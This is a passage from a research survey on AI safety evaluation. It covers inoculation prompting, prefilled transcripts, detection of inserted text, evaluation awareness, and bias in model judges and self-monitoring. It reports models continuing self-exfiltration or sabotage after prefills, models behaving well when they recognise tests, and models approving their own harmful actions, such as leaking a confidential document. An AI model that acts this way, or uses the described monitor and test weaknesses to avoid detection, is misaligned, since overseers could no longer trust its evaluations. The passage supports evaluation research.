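The method also works on a more serious problem, called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave much more widely, for instance by expressing hostility to humans. The wider misbehavior mostly disappeared when they changed the training requests so that the user wanted the insecure code for teaching.

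For a contextualist, the natural explanation is that the two sets of examples show different acts. Giving insecure code to someone who trusts it is sabotage, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it is help. But Tan and colleagues got a similar benefit with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which doesn't excuse sabotage. So the request can have this effect without excusing the behaviour, perhaps just by making it predictable.

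The insecure code is equally dangerous whether the programmer asked for secure code or for a classroom example, because a hacker can break into a website that runs it. The trained models still wrote insecure code after the researchers removed the instruction, even though the wider misbehaviour had become rare.

### Hidden triggers and lost habits

Inoculation prompting doesn't erase the unwanted trait. A model trained on the teaching examples sometimes gave broadly misaligned answers when Tan and colleagues told it "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", although the original model never did.

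In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that the trait can return when a new instruction resembles the one used in training. The new instruction may share some keywords with the original, have the same structure or even say the opposite. Telling a model not to be malicious could therefore make it malicious, which a developer probably wouldn't expect.

The method also fails if the instruction can't produce the trait. In one of their tests, the unwanted trait was hate speech, which the model refused to produce on request, so asking for it during training gave little protection. Riché and colleagues instead trained a removable add-on to produce the unwanted trait, kept it attached while the model learned the wanted one, then took it off. Their simplest version suppressed hate speech and left fewer hidden triggers, but tended to preserve less of the wanted behaviour.

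This loss of good habits is a problem for inoculation prompting too. If every training example contains the instruction, the model may show even the wanted trait only when the instruction is present. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tried to prevent this by adding a small set of clean examples that showed only the wanted trait. These were 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. They paired the clean examples with varied instructions that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, and the rest with the usual inoculation instruction.

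In six experiments with different models and traits, this method preserved more of the wanted behaviour on average than ordinary inoculation prompting, and less of the unwanted behaviour came back under unrelated instructions. The models still misbehaved when explicitly asked to.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer sorts the examples badly. The unwanted trait came back much more often when they put bad replies among the clean examples, which had no instruction asking for the trait. Putting clean replies with the instruction that asked for it made little difference. A developer who isn't sure whether a reply is clean should therefore treat it as bad and include the instruction.

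## Does behaviour in a staged conversation belong to the model?

Inoculation prompting changes only the request, but evaluators sometimes write part of the reply themselves. They insert text, called a prefill, into the model's turn as if the model had produced it, and the model continues from there.

Prefills are useful for studying behaviour that a model rarely begins unprompted. Suppose an agent starts copying a company's confidential files in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and an evaluator wants to know whether it would stop once it had started. She might need a million ordinary runs to collect 100 examples. With a prefill, she can write a transcript in which the agent has already copied some of the files, then see what it does next.

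A model that rarely starts doing something bad may still continue if it believes it has already started. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. Once the model believed it had begun an attempt to copy itself out of the company's control, it generally continued. Anthropic described this as the model deferring too much to a past instance of itself.

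### Two readings of a staged test

On one view, any conversation is a fair test of a language model, because the model is a function that takes a context and gives the probabilities of what comes next. If two contexts match exactly, including any hidden instructions and reasoning, the probabilities are the same no matter who wrote the words. So if an agent continues copying files after a prefill, it would have been just as likely to do so after writing the same words itself.

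On the other reading, the test measures how a model reacts to words it didn't write. A transcript written by an evaluator or another model will rarely be one the tested model would have produced. Its style may differ from the model's, or it may contain reasoning the model would never use, so the model may not react to it as it would to its own words.

Both readings can be right. Text that a model generated itself in the current interaction is on-policy, and text from anywhere else is off-policy. The function can't tell these apart if the words are the same, but the words usually aren't the same. The chance that an agent starts something bad and continues it is

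P(starts and continues) = Σ P(c) × P(continues | c)

The sum runs over every context c in which the agent has started by itself. A prefill gives the evaluator P(continues | c) for the context she wrote, but that context may almost never arise, and the agent may behave differently in contexts that do arise.

The agent starts copying files in 1 of 10,000 tasks. Suppose it continues in 40% of those cases, so that it starts and continues in 4 of every 100,000 tasks. If it continues copying in only 5% of the evaluator's transcripts, because they don't read like its own work, she will estimate 0.5 in 100,000, which is eight times too low.

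### Scarves, origami and inserted opinions

Wang and colleagues tested whether models can tell that someone has inserted text into their turns. A model might reject an inserted plan for a crime simply because it objects to crime, so they used trivial choices, such as whether to knit a scarf or fold origami. The test works like this:

1. GPT-5 writes 1,527 questions and rewords each one seven times. The researchers keep only the questions on which the model under test always makes the same choice. For Claude Opus 4.5, this left 652.
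2. They insert text that argues for or against the model's usual choice. It can go in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in a complete earlier reply.
3. The model continues. If its final choice goes against the inserted text, this counts as resistance.
4. The researchers ask the model whether someone inserted any of its earlier text. It has to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. A correct "not me" counts as detection.

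In the main test, the same model had written the inserted text, but it was responding to an instruction to argue for a given option, not to the prompt in the staged conversation.

Detection and resistance often did not occur together. Opus 4.5 normally chooses a weekend in the countryside over one in the city. In one case, the researchers began its answer with praise for city weekends. The model added more praise, then chose the countryside, but afterwards it identified all the text as its own. The table shows Opus 4.5's results when the inserted text opposed its usual choice.

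| Where the inserted text was | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| In an earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never disowned untampered text in this test, so its denials were always correct. When it accepted text as its own, however, that was only weak evidence that nobody had tampered with it.

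The style of the inserted text mainly affected whether Opus 4.5 detected it, while the model's preferences mainly affected whether it resisted. When another model rephrased the text, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold, but resistance hardly changed. When the text opposed Opus 4.5's preference, the odds of resistance were about 32 times as high as when it agreed, but the odds of detection were less than twice as high. A model that returns to origami may therefore just prefer origami, without having noticed the insertion.

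The detection figures also depend on how the researchers ask. In the strongest version of the test, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the text inserted in its reasoning, but some of this success may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted it. They couldn't write into the hidden reasoning of closed models, so they put a passage with a visible "thinking" label in the reply. When Opus 4.5 explained how it had detected such passages, it cited an unusual structure 97% of the time, usually meaning the label.

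Other models did much better or much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the opposing text in its reasoning and 66% at the start of its answer. Four of the eight models in the study, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost none. Gemma could still notice text that was strange enough, since it detected 96% of passages that the researchers had rewritten in a babyish internet dialect.

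Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that four open reasoning models were similarly poor at detecting changes to their reasoning. The researchers changed half of the models' reasoning passages and warned the models that this might have happened. Accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a passage. In early tests without the warning, accuracy was no better than chance.

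The models were also about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. This suggests that they were noticing oddities rather than recognising their own work. Napa and colleagues couldn't test the leading commercial models, which may be the best at spotting such changes, because outsiders can't edit their reasoning.

### When a model says "not me"

Wang and colleagues also used 500 transcripts in which AI agents do something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked that they looked realistic. The researchers cut each one partway through the misconduct and let the model under test continue. A judge model graded only the new reply and was told not to penalise the tested model for what came before.

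Recent models usually did well. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. But when asked whether it had written the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. Newer models may have become better behaved or better at noticing that the misconduct wasn't theirs, and we can't tell which from the scores.

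The 88% is also hard to interpret because the study had no control. A control would require transcripts in which Opus 4.5 itself had done something equally bad, and these are hard to obtain. If Opus 4.5 would also disown 88% of those, its denials are no evidence that someone else wrote a transcript.

A model's judgement about whether it produced an output can be biased. In tests on ordinary programming tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a successful run as their own than a failed one, regardless of who had produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly every run, including most of its own successful ones. If an evaluator had shown it only other models' work, it would have seemed excellent at detecting prefills.

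Another experiment suggests that Opus 4.5 doesn't disown everything it objects to. The researchers repeated their preference test with 331 questions about morality and about traits such as power-seeking. Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the text inserted in its reasoning, up from 49%, but its ability to distinguish this text from its own fell almost to chance. When it objected, it complained about a loaded question or said it had been overthinking, and almost never said that someone else had written the text. This makes the 88% a little more impressive, although the two tests differ in many ways.

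A small formatting error can also reveal a prefill. Inspect, the software that ran some of the tests, had added tags containing encoded data to GPT-5.2's messages. People reading the transcripts in Inspect's viewer couldn't see the tags, but the models received them. Opus 4.5 sometimes gave the tags as its reason for answering "not me". In one set of everyday chats, removing the tags shifted its attribution rate by 24 percentage points.

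Asking a model about authorship may make it look for signs of tampering. Wang and colleagues gave 14 models conversations in which they had replaced some replies. Several models could pick out the replacements when asked, but when the researchers simply told them to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned anything odd.

### How a model reads its own words

Researchers can look for recognition without asking about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain models are about the next word as they read different texts. Their measure is entropy:

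H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word), and p is the probability the model gives each one. If four words are equally likely, H is 1.39. If one has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, H is 0.17. Lower entropy means the model's prediction is more certain.

Asvin G. and Lindsey collected replies to the same 20 prompts from five models. They then had every model read all the replies, presented as its own. Each model's entropy was lowest on the replies it had really written. Asvin G. and Lindsey summarise the difference between on-policy and off-policy text as a factor of three to four.

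The effect grew with model size. It was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters, but at about 70 billion a model's entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 lower on its own text than on other models' text. The effect also depended on training. A version of Llama trained only to predict text processed its own replies much like anyone else's, while the version trained to act as an assistant did not.

A model may produce this effect without any idea of authorship. After reading a word it considered unlikely, a model tends to be less certain about the next one, and its own text contains fewer such words. Asvin G. and Lindsey found an internal signal that tracks surprise, and artificially increasing it raised the model's entropy, or uncertainty about the next word. They think this explains part of the effect.

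Inserting even a few words into a model's answer can affect the rest of it. When Llama is asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it tends to settle on a particular food before it writes anything. If the researchers begin its answer with "Haggis is", the rest of the answer has higher entropy than when the same words follow a request to describe haggis. The inserted words fit what the model was about to say only when it was asked about haggis.

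Higher entropy could matter in a staged safety test because it spreads probability over more continuations. A bad continuation that would be very rare in the model's own run might become more common, or less common if the model is more inclined to change course. Asvin G. and Lindsey don't measure which happens. They used simple prompts and models well behind the leading ones, and they didn't test long agent runs, where a model's words alternate with web pages and tool results. But they warn that a model behaves differently after a prefill, even one containing reasoning that its developers would like to see.

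### The word "bread"

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model consults its earlier state when it decides whether a word was its own. He showed Claude a sentence and asked it for the first word that came to mind. He then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of its answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 typically said the word was an accident.

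Lindsey then repeated the experiment, but this time he altered Claude's activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. He had worked out which pattern of activations goes with "bread", and he added this pattern while Claude was reading the sentence, before the inserted word. Claude was now more likely to say that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes made up a reason for it.

He tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and ran two controls. In one, he added the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the effect didn't come from tampering in general. In the other, he added the right pattern later, while Claude was reading the question about its intention, and this did not have a similar effect. The visible conversation was the same every time, so Claude's answer must have depended partly on what had happened inside it before the word appeared.

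This favours the second reading of staged tests, at least for a word as out of place as "bread". But Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable. In a related experiment, he told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. Even with the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the thought only about 20% of the time.

Other researchers doubt that results like these show introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition to the injected-thought experiment in which they pushed the model towards a concept with a prompt instead of changing its activations. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, which suggests that they had detected only that something was unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that models can detect an injection but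 name the wrong concept.

Prefills pose a problem for evaluators however this dispute is settled. A model may treat inserted text differently from its own, and detecting an oddity is enough for it to do so. One kind of test may not catch every such reaction. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that in Llama, the mechanism behind the explicit verdict "prefilled" was separate from the signal that links surprise to entropy. A model's behaviour could therefore change in response to a prefill without the model being able to report it.

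### When a model recognises a test

A prefill is only one of many signs that a conversation isn't real. The files may be suspiciously tidy, or the temptation to misbehave too convenient. A model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) recounts two findings from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own), saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs. Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

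Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is safe, meaning it always behaves well. If it is unsafe, it misbehaves half the time when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. The table shows how confident she should be that the model is safe after it behaves well in ten independent tests.

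| Share of tests an unsafe model recognises | Chance that it passes one test | Confidence that the model is safe after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 99.9% |
| Half | 75% | 95% |
| Nine in ten | 95% | 63% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

If an unsafe model recognises every test and behaves well during it, an evaluator learns nothing about its safety from ten good results. More tests of the same kind won't help, just as more questions from a leaked chemistry exam won't show whether a student who has seen them knows chemistry.

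Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They had each model classify 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use by answering several questions about each one. Their score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's line of closed models, the newest scored highest. The companies have since released stronger models, which may well score higher.

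These scores measure recognition when someone asks the model. They don't show that it would consider the question unprompted, or that it would act on its answer. But there is some evidence that recognition can affect behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or weakening a model's internal representation of being in a test changed its behaviour on safety-relevant tasks.

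A model may also misbehave because it recognises that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. A bad result in an obviously artificial test can therefore overstate the danger, just as a good result can understate it.

An evaluator can't rule out that a model recognised a test just because the model never mentions it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models and could use each model's activations to distinguish test prompts from real users' prompts better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on MASK, the honesty benchmark, contained no sign of awareness. The signal in the activations also hardly predicted which prompts would make a model mention a test. Real chats and benchmark questions differ in style and subject, so the signal may partly reflect those differences rather than a belief about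 being tested.

A different problem can arise when suspicion of a test does appear in a model's output. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment, because the model's output referred to being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Telling a model that the situation is real doesn't seem to convince it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models were not convinced by an explicit statement that they were talking to real users. Contexts written in the style of AI researchers raised the models' estimates of the likelihood that they were in a test by 13% to 27%.

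### What evaluators can report or change

The simplest remedy is to describe a staged result accurately. An evaluator can write "After these transcripts, the model continued the sabotage in 5% of cases", which is true no matter who wrote the transcripts. Writing "The model continues sabotage in 5% of cases" requires more evidence, because it is a claim about how the model acts after its own misconduct.

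An evaluator can also report how often the model detects the inserted text and how often it resists it, keeping the two figures separate as Wang and colleagues recommend. She should add how often the model disowns text that it really wrote, because the 88% is hard to interpret without it. She should ask about authorship after the model has continued, because a warning beforehand changes the result. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance, it resisted opposing text 17 to 45 percentage points more often, and in one condition it also turned against more of its own untampered answers.

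Before running anything, she should read the raw request the software sends to the model, which would have exposed the hidden tags in Inspect. She can also make the prefill sound more like the model. Wang and colleagues gave the writer of the inserted text five samples of the tested model's ordinary replies to imitate. For Opus 4.5, detection of the inserted text fell from 34% to 6% in the reasoning, from 35% to 0% at the start of an answer, and from 9% to 0% in an earlier reply. Resistance also fell, but by less.

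A staged transcript can imitate Opus's style exactly and still describe a plan that Opus would never make. For a closer match, an evaluator could run the model many times, save the few runs in which it starts to misbehave on its own, and replay them from that point. If she keeps the whole context, including the hidden reasoning, the model is in the same position as in the original run. Comparing even 30 of these replays with her staged transcripts would give her a rough idea of whether the two produce similar results. If the model never misbehaves on its own in these runs, she can't make the comparison, but she has learned that it rarely does so.

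Which model wrote a transcript also affects whether it looks like a test. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's transcripts from real use. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like a transcript seemed, and all six judges found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. The effect persisted even when the researchers replaced the last nine messages with new ones written by the judging model.

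Li and colleagues therefore advise measuring evaluation awareness with real transcripts from the same family of models as the one under test. If an evaluator compares staged tests of GPT-5.4 with real conversations written by Claude, GPT-5.4 may tell them apart very well, but partly by recognising which model wrote them.

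## Do judges who know the origin judge better or worse?

A judge model may respond to a writer's style even when nobody names the writer. A label such as "written by a person" influences the judge more directly, and an experimenter can change the label without changing the text. If the verdicts then change by more than chance would explain, the label must be the cause.

Experiments have found that labels stating a text's origin affect both people's and models' judgements, though by very different amounts. Most of these experiments use opinions or literary texts, which have no agreed right answer, so it is harder to say whether the labels make judgements better or worse. In the few experiments with a right answer to check against, the stated origin mostly made no difference or made the judging worse.

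### One statement, ten sources

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and one from Mistral) write 4,800 statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns and the sovereignty of Taiwan. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The other nine attributed the statement to a person, a person from China, France or the United States, a language model, or one of the four models by name.

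When no source was given, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing a statement to "an LLM" made little difference, with the largest drop being 0.85 percentage points, for Mistral. Attributing it to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by about 6 points overall and by 24 on international politics, where Grok 2's fell by 14. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Its reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to accept Beijing's position.

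The main weakness is that agreement with an opinion does not measure its quality or truth. DeepSeek's reasoning also suggests that the label led it to rate how well the statement fitted its supposed author rather than whether the statement was right.

### Judges that don't mention the label

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models pairs of texts and asked which was better and why. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence after each text gave its supposed source, and the researchers then swapped the two sentences. For example, if a judge picks the first story in 60 of 100 pairs when it is labelled human and the second is labelled machine-written, but in only 44 after the swap, its preference has shifted by 16 percentage points.

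GPT-4o shifted by that much on stories. The other judges' shifts ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3 27B, always in favour of the human label. On factual answers, GPT-4o shifted by only 6 points.

Marioriyad and colleagues describe an order of preference in which expert sources come first, followed by human, language model and unknown sources. The evidence for the top of this order comes from a single judge and dataset. On factual answers, GPT-4o favoured "expert" by 18 points, "human" by 7 and "language model" by 4, each compared with "unknown".

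The judges mentioned the source in at most 2% of their explanations, so someone who read only the explanations would have missed the effect almost entirely. That reader might also have overestimated the effect of the author's supposed ethnicity, which Qwen3-235B mentioned in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, although the label barely changed which answer it chose.

With 100 pairs, a shift of 6 points is a net change of six verdicts, so the smaller figures are weak evidence. The models are also old, and the researchers asked them for only a brief explanation, which may have left little room to mention a label.

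### A different filename

*Same Text, Different Filename* tests newer judges. The economist Sergey Popov (2026) took four texts that he had written himself and that had never been online. He asked three models to mark their writing quality from 0 to 10, changing only the filename, for instance from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Claude.md". Each model marked each text 152 times under each of six filenames, which gave 10,944 marks. He then repeated the experiment on 90 texts by language models, with two more filenames and 12 marks per filename.

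| Judge | Effect of an AI name on the four human texts | Effect of an AI name on the 90 model-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | −0.13 |

The baseline is a neutral filename or "Sergey" in the middle column and three human names in the last. These effects are 1% to 2% of the scale. An earlier experiment, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), found much larger effects. When the judges could see the models' names, Gemini's preference for texts labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51%.

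The average effect can be small even when the effects on single documents are large. Claude marked a book extract 0.56 points lower when it carried Claude's name than when it carried the names of rivals, but marked an exam answer 0.75 points higher. Such errors cancel out in the average, but they can still harm an individual author whose work a journal rejects.

Four documents are a small sample, and marking each one 152 times doesn't make the sample more representative. The effect of the name also varied with how the text was supplied. Popov had to put the filename in the prompt, and in that set-up the name "Claude" raised the mark Claude gave the exam answer by 0.69 points. In another harness, the name made almost no difference when he supplied the text the same way, and it lowered the mark by 0.28 points when he uploaded the file.

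### Are people or models more biased?

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) compared 556 people with 13 models as judges of literary style. The human-written texts came from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version for 30 of these styles. The judges chose which version better matched the style, with no authorship labels, true labels, or reversed labels.

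| | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Reversed minus true | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

The last row combines two effects, because reversing the labels credits GPT-4's version to a person and Queneau's to a machine. In a second experiment, 14 models judged texts by all 14, and the difference was 25.8 points over 17,596 decisions.

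Most of the styles are a matter of taste, but anyone can check a lipogram, which avoids a chosen letter, here "e". Queneau's version, in Barbara Wright's translation, contains none, while GPT-4's contains nine. The models still chose GPT-4's version in 64% of runs when it was labeled as written by a person, compared with 29% under the true label. Some praised it for leaving out the letter. People didn't make this mistake more often under the false label, although only about 30 judged the lipogram in each condition.

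The original labels compared a celebrated author with a piece of software, so the author's fame could have explained the result. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models, using the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and found a similar bias. The main weakness is that every human text came from one unusual book. Another is that the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found the opposite difference between people and models, using judgments that could be right or wrong. They showed 505 people 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be good because it is traditional. Each person saw either the same label on every comment or no labels, and rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5.

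| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments got a rating of about 3.84 whatever the label. People who saw no label rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones, but the gap was only about 0.5 points among people who thought a person had written them. The second group also finished about three minutes sooner, perhaps because they trusted the writer and read less carefully. When GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, their ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels.

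Several differences between the two experiments could explain why models did so much better in the second. Nahar and colleagues used newer models and a task with clearer standards. Their judges also saw one comment at a time, whereas Haverals and Martin put a human label and an AI label side by side, which makes the contrast hard to ignore. The result on fallacies may not hold for other kinds of reasoning, such as checking a long proof.

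### When a model checks its own work

A coding agent often has to decide whether the code it has just written is safe to use. The code appears in the model's own turn, so it needs no label to show who wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models often rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears in their own turn than when a user presents the same action in a new conversation.

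The researchers tested ten models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B from Google; and GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI. In one experiment, models tried to repair real software faults and rated their own repairs. The software's existing tests then showed which repairs worked.

The measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen working repair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting a tie as half:

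AUROC = P(working > failing) + ½ P(tie)

Suppose a judge rates two working repairs 9 and 6, and two failing ones 7 and 3. There are four ways to pair a working repair with a failing one, and the working repair has the higher rating in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 on average, and one that always rates working code above failing code gets 1.

| Where the model rated its own code | AUROC |
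|---|---|
| In a fresh context, where a user presents the code | 0.99 |
| In a later turn of the conversation in which it wrote the code | 0.92 |
| In the same reply as the code | 0.89 |

A model that gave all its own work two extra points would keep the same AUROC, because the order of the ratings wouldn't change. But if only the failing repairs in the example gain two points, the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.63. Similarly, Khullar and colleagues found that ratings rose more for failing code than for working code, so the models lost some of their ability to tell the two apart.

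In another test, the researchers planted comments in a project to tempt models into writing insecure code. In one setting, a model that had followed such a comment was five times as likely to approve the result when it judged the code as its own work. The largest changes came in a simulation with company emails. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 after it had leaked the document itself. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

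Merely telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. When a user presented insecure code in a fresh context, each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The effect was also much weaker when one model's code was placed in another model's turn, where the AUROC was 0.99 in both formats. A developer who tests a monitor on saved examples from another model could therefore expect an AUROC of 0.99 and get 0.89 in use.

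These tests are short and simple compared with real agent work, and not all models show the effect. When Khullar and colleagues put essays the models hadn't written into the models' turns, seven of the ten models judged them more harmful on average than before, Gemma by 2.4 points. This fits the finding that models can respond differently to their own words and inserted ones, but it also means that a model won't always judge text in its own turn leniently.

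### Favouring one's own answer

Self-attribution bias is different from self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models' outputs. Researchers measure self-attribution bias by keeping the output the same and changing whether it is presented as the judge's own. Tests of self-preference compare different outputs, and the judge's own may be better. For example, it isn't a sign of bias if GPT-5.5 ranks its essay above one by a much weaker model.

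Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to separate bias from quality. They had ten models each choose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 sentences, so a judge couldn't recognise a model by its prose. Each model then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing their source.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same rating. The average advantage judges gave their own selections was then 0.003 points.

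Removing the prose may also have removed the cause of self-preference. In Popov's experiment, the judges could see the style of the model-written texts. Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than their general quality and its own strictness would predict, even under a neutral filename. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its family's texts 0.34 higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its family's 0.28 lower. Self-preference seems to depend on the model, and perhaps on whether it sees a familiar style.

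Chae and colleagues then matched each judge's selections with others it had rated about equally, and labelled each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The label "your own" raised the average rating by 0.43 points, whether or not it was true. All ten judges gave higher ratings under that label. The effect was smaller in a second test with research proposals, at 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. In that test, judges rated proposals labelled as their own slightly less feasible.

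This result is roughly consistent with that of Khullar and colleagues, who found that stating the author had only a small effect. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point out of 10 is about 5%. The main difference is between an explicit label, which has a small effect in both experiments, and having just written the code, which can have a very large one. Judging a story is also more open to influence than judging whether code is insecure.

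### When a label is good evidence

Judges can be right to change their verdict when they learn where a text came from. Someone who reads that a mushroom is safe to eat, for example, should care whether the writer is an expert. Using a label of origin to judge a text is sound if the label is true, predicts the property being judged, and adds evidence beyond what is in the text.

The accuracy of a label can matter as much as the reliability of the author it names. Suppose that doctors answer medical questions correctly 90% of the time and strangers 60%, that both groups write the same number of answers, and that a reader can't check any of them. The table shows how likely an answer is to be right.

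| Share of labels that are true | Answer labelled "doctor" | Answer labelled "stranger" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 60% |
| 80% | 84% | 66% |
| Half, as with a coin toss | 75% | 75% |

Most of the experiments assign labels more or less at random, but the judges don't know that. A judge who trusts a false label has been misled but isn't necessarily unreasonable. Before calling the judge's response biased, a critic should ask how informative the label would have been if it were true.

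| Experiment | Were the labels true? | Would a true label predict what the judge was rating? | Would it add to the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germani and Spitale | Mostly not | It may predict the author's opinion, but not whether the opinion is right | No |
| Marioriyad and colleagues, factual answers | The researchers made them up | Probably, for "expert" | Yes, if the judge can't check the facts |
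| Marioriyad and colleagues, stories | The researchers made them up | Perhaps | Little, since the judge has the whole story |
| Popov | Some were | Perhaps | Little, since the judge has the whole text |
| Haverals and Martin | In one of the two labelled conditions | Hardly, as models without labels chose both versions equally often | Little, and nothing about the letter "e" |
| Nahar and colleagues | Only "human with AI assistance" | No, since half the comments under each label were fallacious | No, since the fallacy is in the text |
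| Chae and colleagues | Half were | No, since the paired selections had similar ratings | No |
| Khullar and colleagues | Yes, for the model's own code | Possibly, if the model knows its own record | Perhaps, but the ratings became less accurate |

GPT-4o's preference for experts on factual questions is the easiest to defend as sound inference, because a judge who couldn't check the facts would have been right to use the labels if they had been true. This defence works badly for stories, because everything that makes a story good is in the text. For GPT-4o, the human label mattered more than twice as much for stories as for facts, but it should have mattered less if judges used labels only to fill gaps in their knowledge. One explanation is that judges are less sure what makes a story good, so even a label with a small influence can decide a close call.

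The comments with fallacies suggest that an accurate label is not enough for good judgment. All of them came from people who had used AI assistance, so the judges who saw that label had accurate information. They still judged the fallacies far worse than judges who had no information, although an argument like "we have always done it this way" is equally bad whoever wrote it.

The size of a judge's response to a label also matters. In the invented medical example, a reader who knows that 80% of the labels are true should be 18 points more confident in an answer labelled "doctor". DeepSeek's fall from 85% to 0% would be hard to justify even if a person from China had written the statement.

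A label can pass all three tests when the judge is known to make a particular kind of error, as with the judges that wrongly flagged Claude 2.1's harmless replies. The model's name was accurate and predicted these errors, and a judge who misread a reply could not have got the same information from the reply itself.

### Hiding names

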